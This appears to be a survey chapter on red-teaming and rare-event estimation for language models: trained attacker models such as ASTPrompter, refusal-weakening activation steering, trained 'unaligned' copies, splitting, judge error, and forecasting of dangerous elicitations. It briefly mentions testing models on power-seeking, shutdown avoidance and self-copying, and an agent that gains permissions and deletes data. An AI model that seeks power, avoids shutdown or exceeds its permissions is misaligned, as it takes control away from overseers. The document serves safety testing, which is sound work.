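The fourth step uses a method called Identity Preference Optimization. Let π be the attacker's current probability for a text and π₀ its probability before training. The method minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where

h = log[π(better) / π(worse)] − log[π₀(better) / π₀(worse)].

Training should therefore increase the attacker's preference for the better text by a fixed margin. The setting β limits how far the attacker can move from its original behaviour, because it may otherwise lose the ability to write fluently.

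Only the order within each pair matters, which could be a problem when failures are rare. Hardy and colleagues note that the judge's scores are close to zero for most safe replies. If failures were very rare, both attempts in almost every pair would get roughly the same safety score, so perplexity would decide the ranking and the attacker would mostly learn to write ordinary text.

### More failures, from fairly ordinary text

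Hardy and colleagues compared their attacker with four other sources of text. The first was an untuned copy of the model, which served as a form of naive Monte Carlo. The second was a copy trained on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings used to test for toxic continuations. The third was AdvPrompter, an earlier method that trains an attacker on its own successes. The fourth was a set of prompts that people had written to provoke chatbots.

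| Source of the text | Typical perplexity | Unsafe replies | Unsafe exchanges (text and reply together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39 | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Copy trained on RealToxicityPrompts | 34 | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| AdvPrompter | 83 | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| Human-written prompts | 72 | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Untuned copy | 21 | 2.6% | 2.0% |

ASTPrompter caused unsafe replies about five times as often as the best alternative and 15 times as often as the untuned copy. But these results come from a single training run, and ASTPrompter had some supervision from RealToxicityPrompts.

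The paper's summary reports the fivefold improvement alongside a claim that the attacker's texts are 2.1 times more likely, but the two figures come from different comparisons. The fivefold improvement is over the copy trained on RealToxicityPrompts, whose texts were slightly more likely than ASTPrompter's. The factor of 2.1 matches the comparison with AdvPrompter and applies to each token, so over 20 tokens it compounds to about three million. By the same calculation, a typical 20-token text from ASTPrompter is about 160,000 times less likely than one from the untuned copy. Hardy and colleagues describe the change in perplexity from normal text as almost nothing, which seems to understate it.

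They also trained attackers with values of γ from 0 to 1. This is useful evidence about what the likelihood term does, because Lee and colleagues made no such comparison for aircraft. Lower values of γ produced more failures from less likely text. Within each method, however, the likelier texts succeeded more often. These findings are compatible because an attacker rewarded only for success drifts towards unlikely text, even though such text isn't especially effective.

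These results don't show that ASTPrompter can find rare failures, such as one that happens once in a million replies, where the search would be far more valuable. The untuned copy got an unsafe reply about once in 38 attempts, so 10,000 ordinary continuations would draw about 260 unsafe replies, using more likely text than ASTPrompter's.

### Likely according to whom?

The flight model described how pilots fly. Hardy and colleagues instead used the tested model's own probabilities, which describe how that model would continue a conversation. An untuned model has learned from a huge amount of human writing, so its probabilities are a rough guide to text in general, but a much worse guide to what users type. A parent's hurried, misspelt question about a child's medicine may have a higher perplexity than a polished paragraph of news, even though users are more likely to type something like the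 question.

The measure also depends on the system under test, so replacing one language model with another changes which prompts count as likely. When Hardy and colleagues paired an attacker trained on the model Qwen 7B with Qwen itself, the attacker's texts had a typical perplexity of 3. When they paired it with Llama, the figure was 12. Aircraft testing doesn't have this problem, because replacing TCAS with ACAS X doesn't change how often pilots turn left. A developer could also make a language model's failure look less likely by training the model to assign the prompt a lower probability, without improving its reply.

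The tested model's probabilities are the right ones for studying what it might write when left to continue its own text. This is closer to the aim of Hardy and colleagues, who wanted examples for safety training at an early stage and cite evidence that models learn better from text with low perplexity. Such text also gets past filters that block strange-looking prompts. In a preliminary experiment, they used the attacker's texts as bad examples to train GPT-2, a small older model. The average unsafe score of its replies fell by 44% in one test and 53% in another.

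Estimating the risk to users would require a disturbance model fitted to real prompts. Companies that run chatbots have the records to build one, as OpenAI's tests on past ChatGPT conversations show, but outside researchers usually lack such records.

### When the judge is wrong

An NMAC is defined by two distances, so a simulator can identify one with little risk of error. In ASTPrompter, "unsafe" means whatever Llama Guard rates as unsafe. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that its ratings depend only on the text, while real harm also depends on who is reading and why. They used Llama Guard both to train the attacker and to score the results, which gives ASTPrompter an advantage over alternatives such as the human-written prompts.

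A search can exploit the judge's mistakes as easily as the model's. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge flags every harmful reply but also one in every 1,000 harmless ones. About 10 of every 11 flagged replies will be false alarms, and a search rewarded for flags may well learn to produce more false alarms.

Hong and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that had been trained to avoid toxic replies and had scored 0% on an official toxicity test. Their search found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier rated as toxic. In one of the four examples they display, the model tells the user that becoming a doctor isn't realistic because the user is a language model. The classifier gave this reply a 94% chance of being toxic. The other three replies are also confused or false, but not toxic in any ordinary sense. The remaining prompts may include real failures, but someone would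 have to read the replies to find out.

The attacker can also be to blame for a failure, as pedestrians were when they walked into stopped cars. An untuned model continues text in the style it is given, so an attacker can get an unsafe reply by writing something unsafe first. Hardy and colleagues report that their attackers steered conversations towards politics, sex and profanity. The attacker can be rewarded for this directly through the term that scores its text and the reply together. When Hardy and colleagues retrained GPT-2, the unsafe score for whole exchanges fell by only 12–15%, probably because the attacker's half was still unsafe.

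Their tests on other models point the same way. They trained attackers on four models and tried each attacker on all four:

| Attacker trained on | Average unsafe score of the replies, across the four tested models |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.66–0.76 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.22–0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21–0.24 |
| TinyLlama | 0.06–0.07 |

Results differed tenfold between attackers but very little between tested models. Because attacks carry over, a tester can prepare them on one model and use them on another. But a test that gives four models nearly the same score reveals little about the weaknesses of any one of them. An equivalent of the blame rule for cars would count a failure only if the judge rated the attacker's text as safe.

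### Searching for wrong answers

Asking questions that have a correct answer can reduce the dependence on a judge's opinion. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a tree search. It is a falsification method, because its score does not depend on how likely anyone is to ask the question.

The search begins with questions that the tested model got wrong on an existing test. A second model, usually GPT-5.2, then writes new questions in one of two ways. A *macro* step groups the questions asked so far, picks a typical one from each group, and requests a question on a topic unlike any of them. A *micro* step makes a small change to one earlier question, such as swapping a name or a quantity. The second model can search the web and run Python to work out the reference answer, and a judge compares the tested model's answer with it.

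The search chooses which question to build on next using the same kind of rule as the tree search for ACAS X. The rule favours questions that have often led to errors, with a bonus for those the search has rarely built on. It also divides the effort between macro and micro steps.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two earlier methods on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that can follow instructions. AutoDetect identifies weak topics and writes harder questions about them, while PAIR repeatedly rewrites a single question. The table shows the share of generated questions that the model got wrong:

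| Source of the first questions | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 45% | 35% | 75% |
| MBPP (programming) | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 56% | 40% | 78% |

ProbeLLM did best throughout and cost less than 10 cents per question. But PAIR was designed to get around safety training, and Huang and colleagues include it only as a reference point. A comparison with GPT-5.2 writing hard questions, using the same tools but no tree, would have been more informative. Huang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the error rate and the split between macro and micro steps. They take this as support for letting the search choose the split, but we would also expect this result if the split didn't matter.

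Some of the recorded errors may come from wrong reference answers supplied by the question writer. Five people with a background in computer science checked a sample and judged 93.6% of the reference answers to be correct. If a model answered the other 6.4% correctly, the judge would mark it wrong. For a model with an apparent error rate of 30%, these questions could make up about a fifth of the failures. GPT-5.2 got 32% of questions wrong when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote them, but 46% when Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, did. Llama may have supplied more wrong reference answers.

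### From failures to patterns

ProbeLLM also sorts the failures for human readers, as the decision tree did for ACAS X. A language model describes the error in each failure, an algorithm groups failures with similar questions and errors, and a language model summarizes each group. The summarizing model receives a few typical failures, along with a few from the edge of the group paired with the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. The pairs are meant to keep the summary from claiming too much. One summary describes a model that designs a database with a separate table for authors but also stores the author's name in the table of books, so the two tables can hold different names for the same author.

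About 400 failures of Llama 3.1 8B fell into 19 groups. To test whether the groups made sense, Huang and colleagues showed people four failures from one group and one from another. People picked out the odd one 93% of the time, while guessing would give 20%. They also rated the summaries between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy, detail and usefulness.

Summarizing failures by group could save an expert a lot of reading, but 37% of the Llama failures and about half of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet failures didn't fit into any group. With AutoDetect and PAIR, the ungrouped shares for Llama were higher, at 61% and 77%. Someone who read only the summaries would miss all of these failures, and an unusual but serious failure is especially likely to be among them.

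### Language models that choose actions

Chakraborty and colleagues tested language models as drivers, which is closer to AST's original setting. Their search altered the sensor readings and wording in the prompt, and tried each version five times to see how consistently the model chose the same action.

Chakraborty and colleagues' results are weak evidence that the search finds unstable prompts better than random sampling would. For each traffic situation, they ran one search long enough to cover most or all of the 240 possible prompts and two shorter ones that covered about 60 each. A prompt counted as unstable if its five attempts produced at least three different actions. On average, 45% of the prompts in the long search were unstable, compared with 43% and 45% in the short ones. They conclude that the short searches are efficient, but a random quarter of the prompts would have contained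 about the same share of unstable ones.

In an earlier test with manual changes, shuffling the order of the details in the prompt often changed the model's action, even though the traffic was the same. In the long search, about 60% of versions were unstable for Llama 3.2 3B and 24% for Qwen 3 8B.

Chakraborty and colleagues then used the stored results to predict when a model would be unstable in new traffic. The predictions scored from 0.45 to 0.88, depending on the model and the search, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers had searched only 20 situations per model, and they warn that the results may not carry over to very different traffic.

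## Estimating how often one prompt produces a rare output

ASTPrompter and ProbeLLM look for prompts that lead to failures. But a chatbot can also fail on a prompt it has handled safely many times, because it draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If a model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who tries the prompt once will almost certainly record it as safe. But if users sent that prompt 10,000 times a day, it would produce about one harmful answer a day.

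In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful output goes unseen when each request is tried only once. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test, without adding anything designed to get around the models' safety training. For each request, each model gave one *greedy* answer, produced by always choosing the most likely next token, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A small language model judged the answers.

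| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of attempts also affects which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen when each request got only a few attempts, but to more when each got over 1,000.

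These figures depend heavily on the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even for a model that never failed. Olmo's result suggests that the judge's error rate is lower. If every flag on Olmo's answers were a false alarm, and they were spread evenly over the requests, the rate would be about one in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms would explain only a small part of Llama's 74%. But the judge might make more mistakes on Llama's answers, since different models word their refusals differently.

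The test took more than three million answers per model, and it still gives little information about failures rarer than one in 10,000. Three methods published in 2026 are meant to measure such low rates with fewer answers.

### A less cautious copy of the model

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, as in the estimates of crash rates. Their proposal distribution is an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They make the copy by *activation steering*, which changes a network's internal numbers, or activations, while it runs. To make harmful answers more likely, they weaken a pattern of activations associated with refusing. To study other failures, such as flattering the user or inventing facts, they strengthen a pattern associated with each failure.

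Each harmful answer's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose the original starts to comply with a request once in 5,000 attempts, the copy does so half the time, and the two are identical from then on. If half of the answers that start this way are harmful, 1,000 answers from the copy will contain about 250 harmful ones. Each has a weight of (1/5,000)/(1/2) = 0.0004, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0004 / 1,000, or one in 10,000.

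The copy differs from the original at every token, so over several hundred tokens the weights can become very unequal. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the copy's probabilities with the original's, or by using the copy only for the opening and the original for the rest. Every token generated by the original contributes a factor of 1 to the weight, as unaltered drivers did in the Michigan traffic simulations. Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to choose how strongly to steer, how much to blend and when to switch, using a tenth of the requests.

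With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates roughly matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers than naive Monte Carlo. They say 500 are enough to estimate a failure rate of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

The comparison is least reliable for the rarest failures. At a rate of one in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary answers contain only one failure on average, which is too few to check an estimate against. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the ordinary answers contained no failures. Some of their estimates are far below one in 10,000, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to confirm by ordinary sampling.

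The estimates also apply only to the exact wording of a request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. Another model paraphrased the request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective, and the worst paraphrase had an estimated rate of 28%. A low rate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe on the topic.

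### Training a copy to fail more often

Angell and colleagues first need some harmful answers to choose their settings, and these may be hard to get if the failure is very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues avoid this problem in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) by training a copy of the model to produce the event. One of them, Hongseok Namkoong, also co-wrote the 2018 study of crashes on a simulated highway.

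Training changes the numbers that the model learned, which are usually called its weights. They are called parameters here to keep them apart from importance weights. The copy starts out identical to the original, and training goes as follows:

1. Draw 128 outputs from the copy.
2. Give each output a score of S − λR. S is a graded signal of progress towards the event, R measures how far the copy has moved from the original, and λ sets the balance between them.
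3. Change the parameters slightly to raise the average score.
4. Adjust λ according to how unequal the importance weights are.
5. Repeat 300 times. Then stop training, and use fresh outputs to estimate the probability.

Suppose the event is that a particular word appears in the output. S is then the average log-probability that the copy gives to this word at each step. This provides guidance even when the word never appears, much as the distance between two aircraft does when they don't collide. R is the sum, over all the steps, of

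Σ q(u) × log[q(u) / p(u)],

where u runs over every possible next token, and q and p are its probabilities under the copy and the original. R is zero if the two agree at every step, and it grows as the copy concentrates on tokens that the original would rarely choose.

The balance between S and R is delicate. If λ is too small, the copy settles on a few ways of producing the event and neglects the others, so most estimates are too low. If λ is too large, the event stays rare. Yang and colleagues therefore monitor the ratio

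(sum of the weights)² / (number of outputs × sum of the squared weights).

This ratio equals 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average, as in the section on crash rates. Equal weights give a ratio of 1. Once at least a tenth of the outputs contain the event, the target ratio among those outputs is 0.1, which corresponds to a c of 3. If the ratio falls below the target, λ rises, which moves the copy back towards the original.

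Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can look good even when the copy leaves out an important way for the event to happen, just as nearly every team missed crash B in the earlier example.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, the rarest with probabilities of about 10⁻⁹. They used two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma 2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events required only that a certain token appear somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Others required three tokens, or text that a simple classifier rated as profane.

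The tests use single tokens because their probability can be checked independently. The researchers added up the probability that the model gave the token at each step, rather than waiting for the token to appear. About a million ordinary outputs were enough to measure a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ with a standard error below 1%. This shortcut makes training a copy unnecessary for single tokens, so the tests matter only as stand-ins for failures that have no shortcut.

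For each event, they made many separate estimates and calculated

|log₁₀(estimate / true probability)|.

An error of 1 means that the estimate is ten times too high or too low. The reported figure is the 95th percentile of these errors, so a result of 1 means that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. The more common measure, the average squared relative error, penalizes large overestimates much more than large underestimates. An estimate of a hundredth of the true value has a squared relative error of less than 1, while an estimate ten times too high has one of 81. A method that nearly always guesses too low can therefore look accurate if none of its rare, enormous overestimates occurs during the test.

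The table shows how many outputs of GPT-2 Small it took to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten. The last column compares computing time, including training.

| Event | Probability | Naive Monte Carlo | Trained copy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, within 50 (average of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |
| "the", "was" and "connect" in that order, within 10 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
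| The same three in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| "the", "was" and "and" in that order, within 10 | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |

For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the geometric mean speed-up on GPT-2 Small was more than 800-fold at every output length and accuracy level that Yang and colleagues plotted. Using the geometric mean keeps a few very large gains from dominating the average.

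The speed-up is much smaller than the saving in outputs because training takes as long as generating about 46,000 ordinary outputs. For the common event in the last row, training made the process about 60 times slower. In the profanity test at the strictest threshold, GPT-2 Small's trained copy needed only 64 outputs, compared with 34,858 for naive Monte Carlo, but here too, training the copy took longer than generating 34,858 ordinary outputs would have.

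Events that can happen in several ways are harder to estimate. For example, three words can appear in six orders, and the copy has to keep all six in roughly the right proportions. There are many more than six ways to write a harmful answer, which is a reason for caution about real failures. Estimation also took about four times as many outputs with Gemma 2 as with GPT-2 Small for single tokens of similar rarity.

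Yang and colleagues tested two versions of the cross-entropy method, which O'Kelly and colleagues had used for highway crashes, and neither had a measurable advantage over naive Monte Carlo on the 50-token events. The trained copy did better partly because the effect of a small change in each parameter on the score can be calculated during training. That calculation isn't possible with a traffic simulator that treats the driving program as a black box.

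For a real failure, someone has to design the signal S. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. The signal could reward only the delete command, and a separate check could then decide whether the whole failure had happened. A signal that is too broad mostly wastes outputs, while one that is too narrow makes the copy miss some of the failures. In a preliminary test with word events, both kinds of signal increased the error.

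### Copying the promising answers

*Splitting* makes failures more common among the sampled answers without altering the model. The tester starts many answers to the same prompt, pauses them partway, copies the ones that look likely to end in failure and drops some of the others. Each answer carries a share of the total probability, and its copies divide that share between them.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026) took their version from protein simulations, where researchers have used it since 1996. At each pause, they sort the unfinished answers into groups and give each group about the same number of places. They fill these places by drawing from the group's members, favouring those with larger shares, and then divide the group's total share equally among the places.

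In this invented example, ten answers start with a share of 0.1 each. There are two pauses, and at each one the answers fall into two groups with five places each:

| | Promising answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| First pause, before copying | 1 with a share of 0.1 | 9 with a total share of 0.9 |
| First pause, after copying | 5 with a share of 0.02 each | 5 with a share of 0.18 each |
| Second pause, before copying | 1 with a share of 0.02 | 9 with a total share of 0.98 |
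| Second pause, after copying | 5 with a share of 0.004 each | 5 with a share of 0.196 each |

Between the pauses, four of the five promising answers turned into refusals and joined the other group. If two of the last five promising answers, each with a weight of 0.004, end up harmful and none of the others do, the estimated failure probability is 2 × 0.004 = 0.8%. Ten independent answers could only have given an estimate that was a multiple of 10%. With a true rate of 0.8%, they would have given 0% about 92% of the time.

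The copying doesn't bias the estimate. Suppose an answer with share w is in a group with total share W and n places. It fills nw/W places on average, each with a share of W/n, so the combined share of its copies averages w. This is true however the tester forms the groups, though bad groups make the estimates vary more.

The copies all start with the same words, however, so the tester learns less from five copies of one opening than from five different openings. If none of the original ten answers had started promisingly, the tester would have had nothing useful to copy.

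It is hard to tell which unfinished answers are promising. A judge's score helps little at first, because the opening words are rarely harmful in themselves. Liu and colleagues therefore start by grouping answers with similar internal activations, and switch to the judge's score later. Giving each group the same number of places directs more effort to unusual answers, so they don't need to know which group is dangerous. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies another form of splitting to the activations themselves.

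### A modest gain from splitting

In their main test, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model would continue an innocent opening with something toxic. From about a million stories sampled in the ordinary way, they estimated a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Splitting was about twice as efficient as naive Monte Carlo with their better ways of grouping, but less than half as efficient when grouping by the judge's score alone, and less than a fifth as efficient with random grouping.

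A factor of two isn't much, and even with 14,336 stories per estimate, the standard deviation of the estimates was still about 1.6 times the true rate. Liu and colleagues also report that the average of 40 estimates was within 1% to 4% of the reference rate, but that rate is based on only 13 toxic stories, so its own standard error is about 28%.

Angell and colleagues' altered copy did worse than splitting in this test. The same formula gives it an efficiency of about 0.6, compared with the 10- to 20-fold saving in the original study. The two studies used different models, prompts and settings, and Liu and colleagues ran the altered-copy method themselves. Even so, the gap suggests that a saving on one task may not carry over to another.

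Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 answers per estimate. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five estimates. The naive Monte Carlo column is calculated from the reference rate.

| Type of request | Reference rate | Naive Monte Carlo | Altered copy | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.59 ± 0.50% | 1.79 ± 0.63% | 2.23 ± 0.52% |
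| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 3.79 ± 0.60% | 2.13 ± 0.72% | 3.19 ± 0.76% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.25 ± 0.16% | 0.57 ± 0.13% | 0.31 ± 0.07% |

Splitting came closer to the reference than the altered copy did on all three. But on the first two, naive Monte Carlo would have done at least as well, because the failures weren't rare. Only the third shows a benefit from splitting, and five estimates are too few to say how large it is.

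Splitting with activations has a more distinctive advantage when the definition of a failure changes. For another story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the reference rate from 44 to 289 per million. When they reused the stories they already had, splitting with activations gave estimates of 285 to 295 per million, but the altered copy gave only 121. Its settings favoured the most toxic stories, so it had produced too few of the milder ones that now counted. This could matter a lot for expert review, because people often refine what they count as a failure after reading some examples.

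### What each method needs

| | Altered copy | Trained copy | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Activations and token probabilities | Parameters and token probabilities | Activations for the best version, otherwise only the ability to continue an unfinished answer |
| Examples of the failure | Yes, to choose the settings | No | No |
| Graded signal | No | Yes, and training must be able to follow it | Some way to group unfinished answers |
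| Main test with a known answer | Rates down to about 10⁻⁴ | Rates down to about 10⁻⁹, for word events | A rate of about 10⁻⁵ |

A company can run any of these methods on its own models, but outsiders usually can't see a commercial chatbot's parameters or activations. They could still use the simpler form of splitting if the company let them continue unfinished answers, though that form did worse than naive Monte Carlo in the story test.

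The trained copy has the best evidence for extremely rare events, but only from short outputs and with a signal that matches the event almost perfectly. The altered copy is more practical when harmful answers are uncommon but a tester can still collect some. Splitting suits cases where the definition may change. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. An agent may write many thousands of tokens in one task, and it would be much harder to keep the importance weights stable over that length.

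All three methods also need a judge to decide whether a finished output is a failure. Yang and colleagues could check with certainty whether an output contained a word, but when the failure is a harmful answer, the judge's mistakes may limit the estimate's accuracy more than sampling error does.

### False alarms at one in a million

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest that estimates how often users see content that breaks the site's rules, with a language model as the judge. If the true rate is p, the judge catches a fraction r of the real violations, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of everything else, then the measured rate is

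rp + f(1 − p).

As in the earlier example of a mistaken judge, false alarms can outnumber real failures when p is small. For a failure that happens once in a million answers, and a judge that catches 90% of failures, the formula gives:

| False alarms | Measured rate, per million | Share of flags that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10.9 | 8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.9 | 47% |
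| 1 in 10 million | 1.0 | 90% |

A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers would overstate a failure rate of one in a million about a thousandfold. Missed failures distort the estimate much less. A judge that caught only half of the failures and raised no false alarms would understate the rate by a factor of two.

If the tester knows r and f, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

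p = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

But at a rate of one in a million, the correction needs an extremely precise estimate of f. Suppose the true value is 0.0010 and the tester estimates 0.0011. The corrected rate is then about −110 per million. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates were negative on a data set where the false-alarm rate was based on only three human labels. The correction also fails if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that missed most failures and points out that a reported rate of 0% from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate.

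Measuring the judge's false-alarm rate, f, precisely enough could take as much sampling as estimating the failure rate directly. To show with 95% confidence that f is below one in 10 million, the tester would have to run the judge on 30 million harmless answers without a single false alarm. If those were ordinary answers to the prompt, collecting them would also produce about 30 real failures, which the tester could count.

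An importance sampling estimate still includes false alarms, because on average it equals the rate at which the judge would flag the original model's answers, correctly or not. But importance sampling makes human checking much more practical. With naive Monte Carlo and one false alarm per 1,000 answers, an expert would have to read about 1,100 flagged answers for each real failure. If an altered copy gave 1,000 answers and the judge flagged 250, many of them correctly, the expert could read all 250 in about 21 hours, at five minutes each. Counting the false alarms as zero would then remove them from the estimate.

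The expert can save more time by starting with the flagged answers that have the largest importance weights, since these affect the estimate most. Similarly, when their measured rate jumps, Dobi and colleagues send the most influential flagged items to specialists before accepting the change as real. The expert also has to read a sample of the answers the judge passed, because the flagged answers don't include the failures it missed.

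## Estimating rare failures across many prompts

The methods in the previous section estimate how often a model fails on one prompt. A deployed chatbot receives millions of prompts that no tester has tried, and a few of them may be far riskier than anything in the test set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how risky those few will be. It measures how risk rises across the riskiest prompts in a small random sample and extends the trend, rather than searching for the worst prompts.

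### Extending the trend

The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the failure. It works like a miss distance because it distinguishes a prompt that fails once in a million attempts from one that fails once in a thousand, even if no answer in the test set fails.

*Extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples, shows that for many kinds of data these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel and use it as follows (all logarithms are natural):

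1. Convert each test prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores. In a test set of m prompts, about i/m of all prompts should score at least as high as the i-th highest.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points, where S is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
4. For a deployment with n prompts, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert this back into a probability.

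In this invented example, a tester has 1,000 prompts. The ten highest scores cover the range from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000, and the fitted line has a = −8.0 and b = −27.9.

| Share of prompts at least this risky | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.91 | 10⁻⁸ | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.63 | 10⁻⁶ | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2.34 | 10⁻⁴·⁵ | forecast |
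| 1 in 100,000 | −2.05 | 10⁻³·⁴ | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by three quarters. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should fail about once in 2,400 attempts, roughly 400 times as often as the riskiest prompt in the test set. But the forecast is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the line had passed through 10⁻⁷ at one in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been about 100 times lower.

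Small risks can add up across many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, running each once gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk, along with the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a given threshold.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main tests, Jones and colleagues tried to elicit information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances from several Claude models, using 100,000 prompts per substance written by a language model. Sampling enough answers to measure every elicitation probability would have taken a lot of compute, so they mostly calculated the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a key word within it. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with fitting a bell curve to all the scores. The errors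 below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Average error, line | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability (fixed sentence) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold (key word) | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure (fixed sentence) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The test sets had 100 to 1,000 prompts. The simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000 in the first row and up to 500,000 in the third.

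An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The fixed sentences were usually so improbable that even a large relative error was small in absolute terms, so these misses matter less than they seem to.

In a smaller but more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and looked for the key word anywhere in them. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test set. But the forecasts reached only 10,000 prompts, and the probabilities were higher, which leaves less room for large errors.

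Jones and colleagues also tested 100,000 *system prompts*, the instructions developers use to set a model's role. The model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no system prompt in the test set made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

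The forecasts can also help testers plan a search. In one experiment, a tester had to choose between many prompts from a cheap attacker and fewer from an expensive one. Using the forecasts, the tester would have chosen the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

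In the main tests, the forecast of the highest elicitation probability was too low only 34% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain why such forecasts tend to be too high. The usual formula for the second step treats the top test prompts as slightly more common than they typically are, so the estimated risk rises too steeply as prompts get rarer. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but they point out that the size of the overestimate depends on the model and the sample, so a developer shouldn't rely on it as a safety margin.

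### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with their own estimates of how often each prompt produces any harmful answer. They then calculate the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a failure rate above a threshold:

1 − (share of test prompts at or below the threshold)ⁿ.

If 1% of the test prompts fail more than a tenth of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

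This formula uses the test results directly, without fitting a curve. If no test prompt is above the threshold, it gives a chance of zero however large n is, so it can't forecast a prompt worse than any in the test set. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues do extend to such prompts, and Angell and colleagues suggest that their own estimates could also improve those forecasts.

To test the method, they had the language model Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings as the test set, and predicted the risk of the rest. The predictions were close, but the split was random, so nearly every request would have had rewordings in both parts. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of the same requests, but not whether it can predict the risk of new requests.

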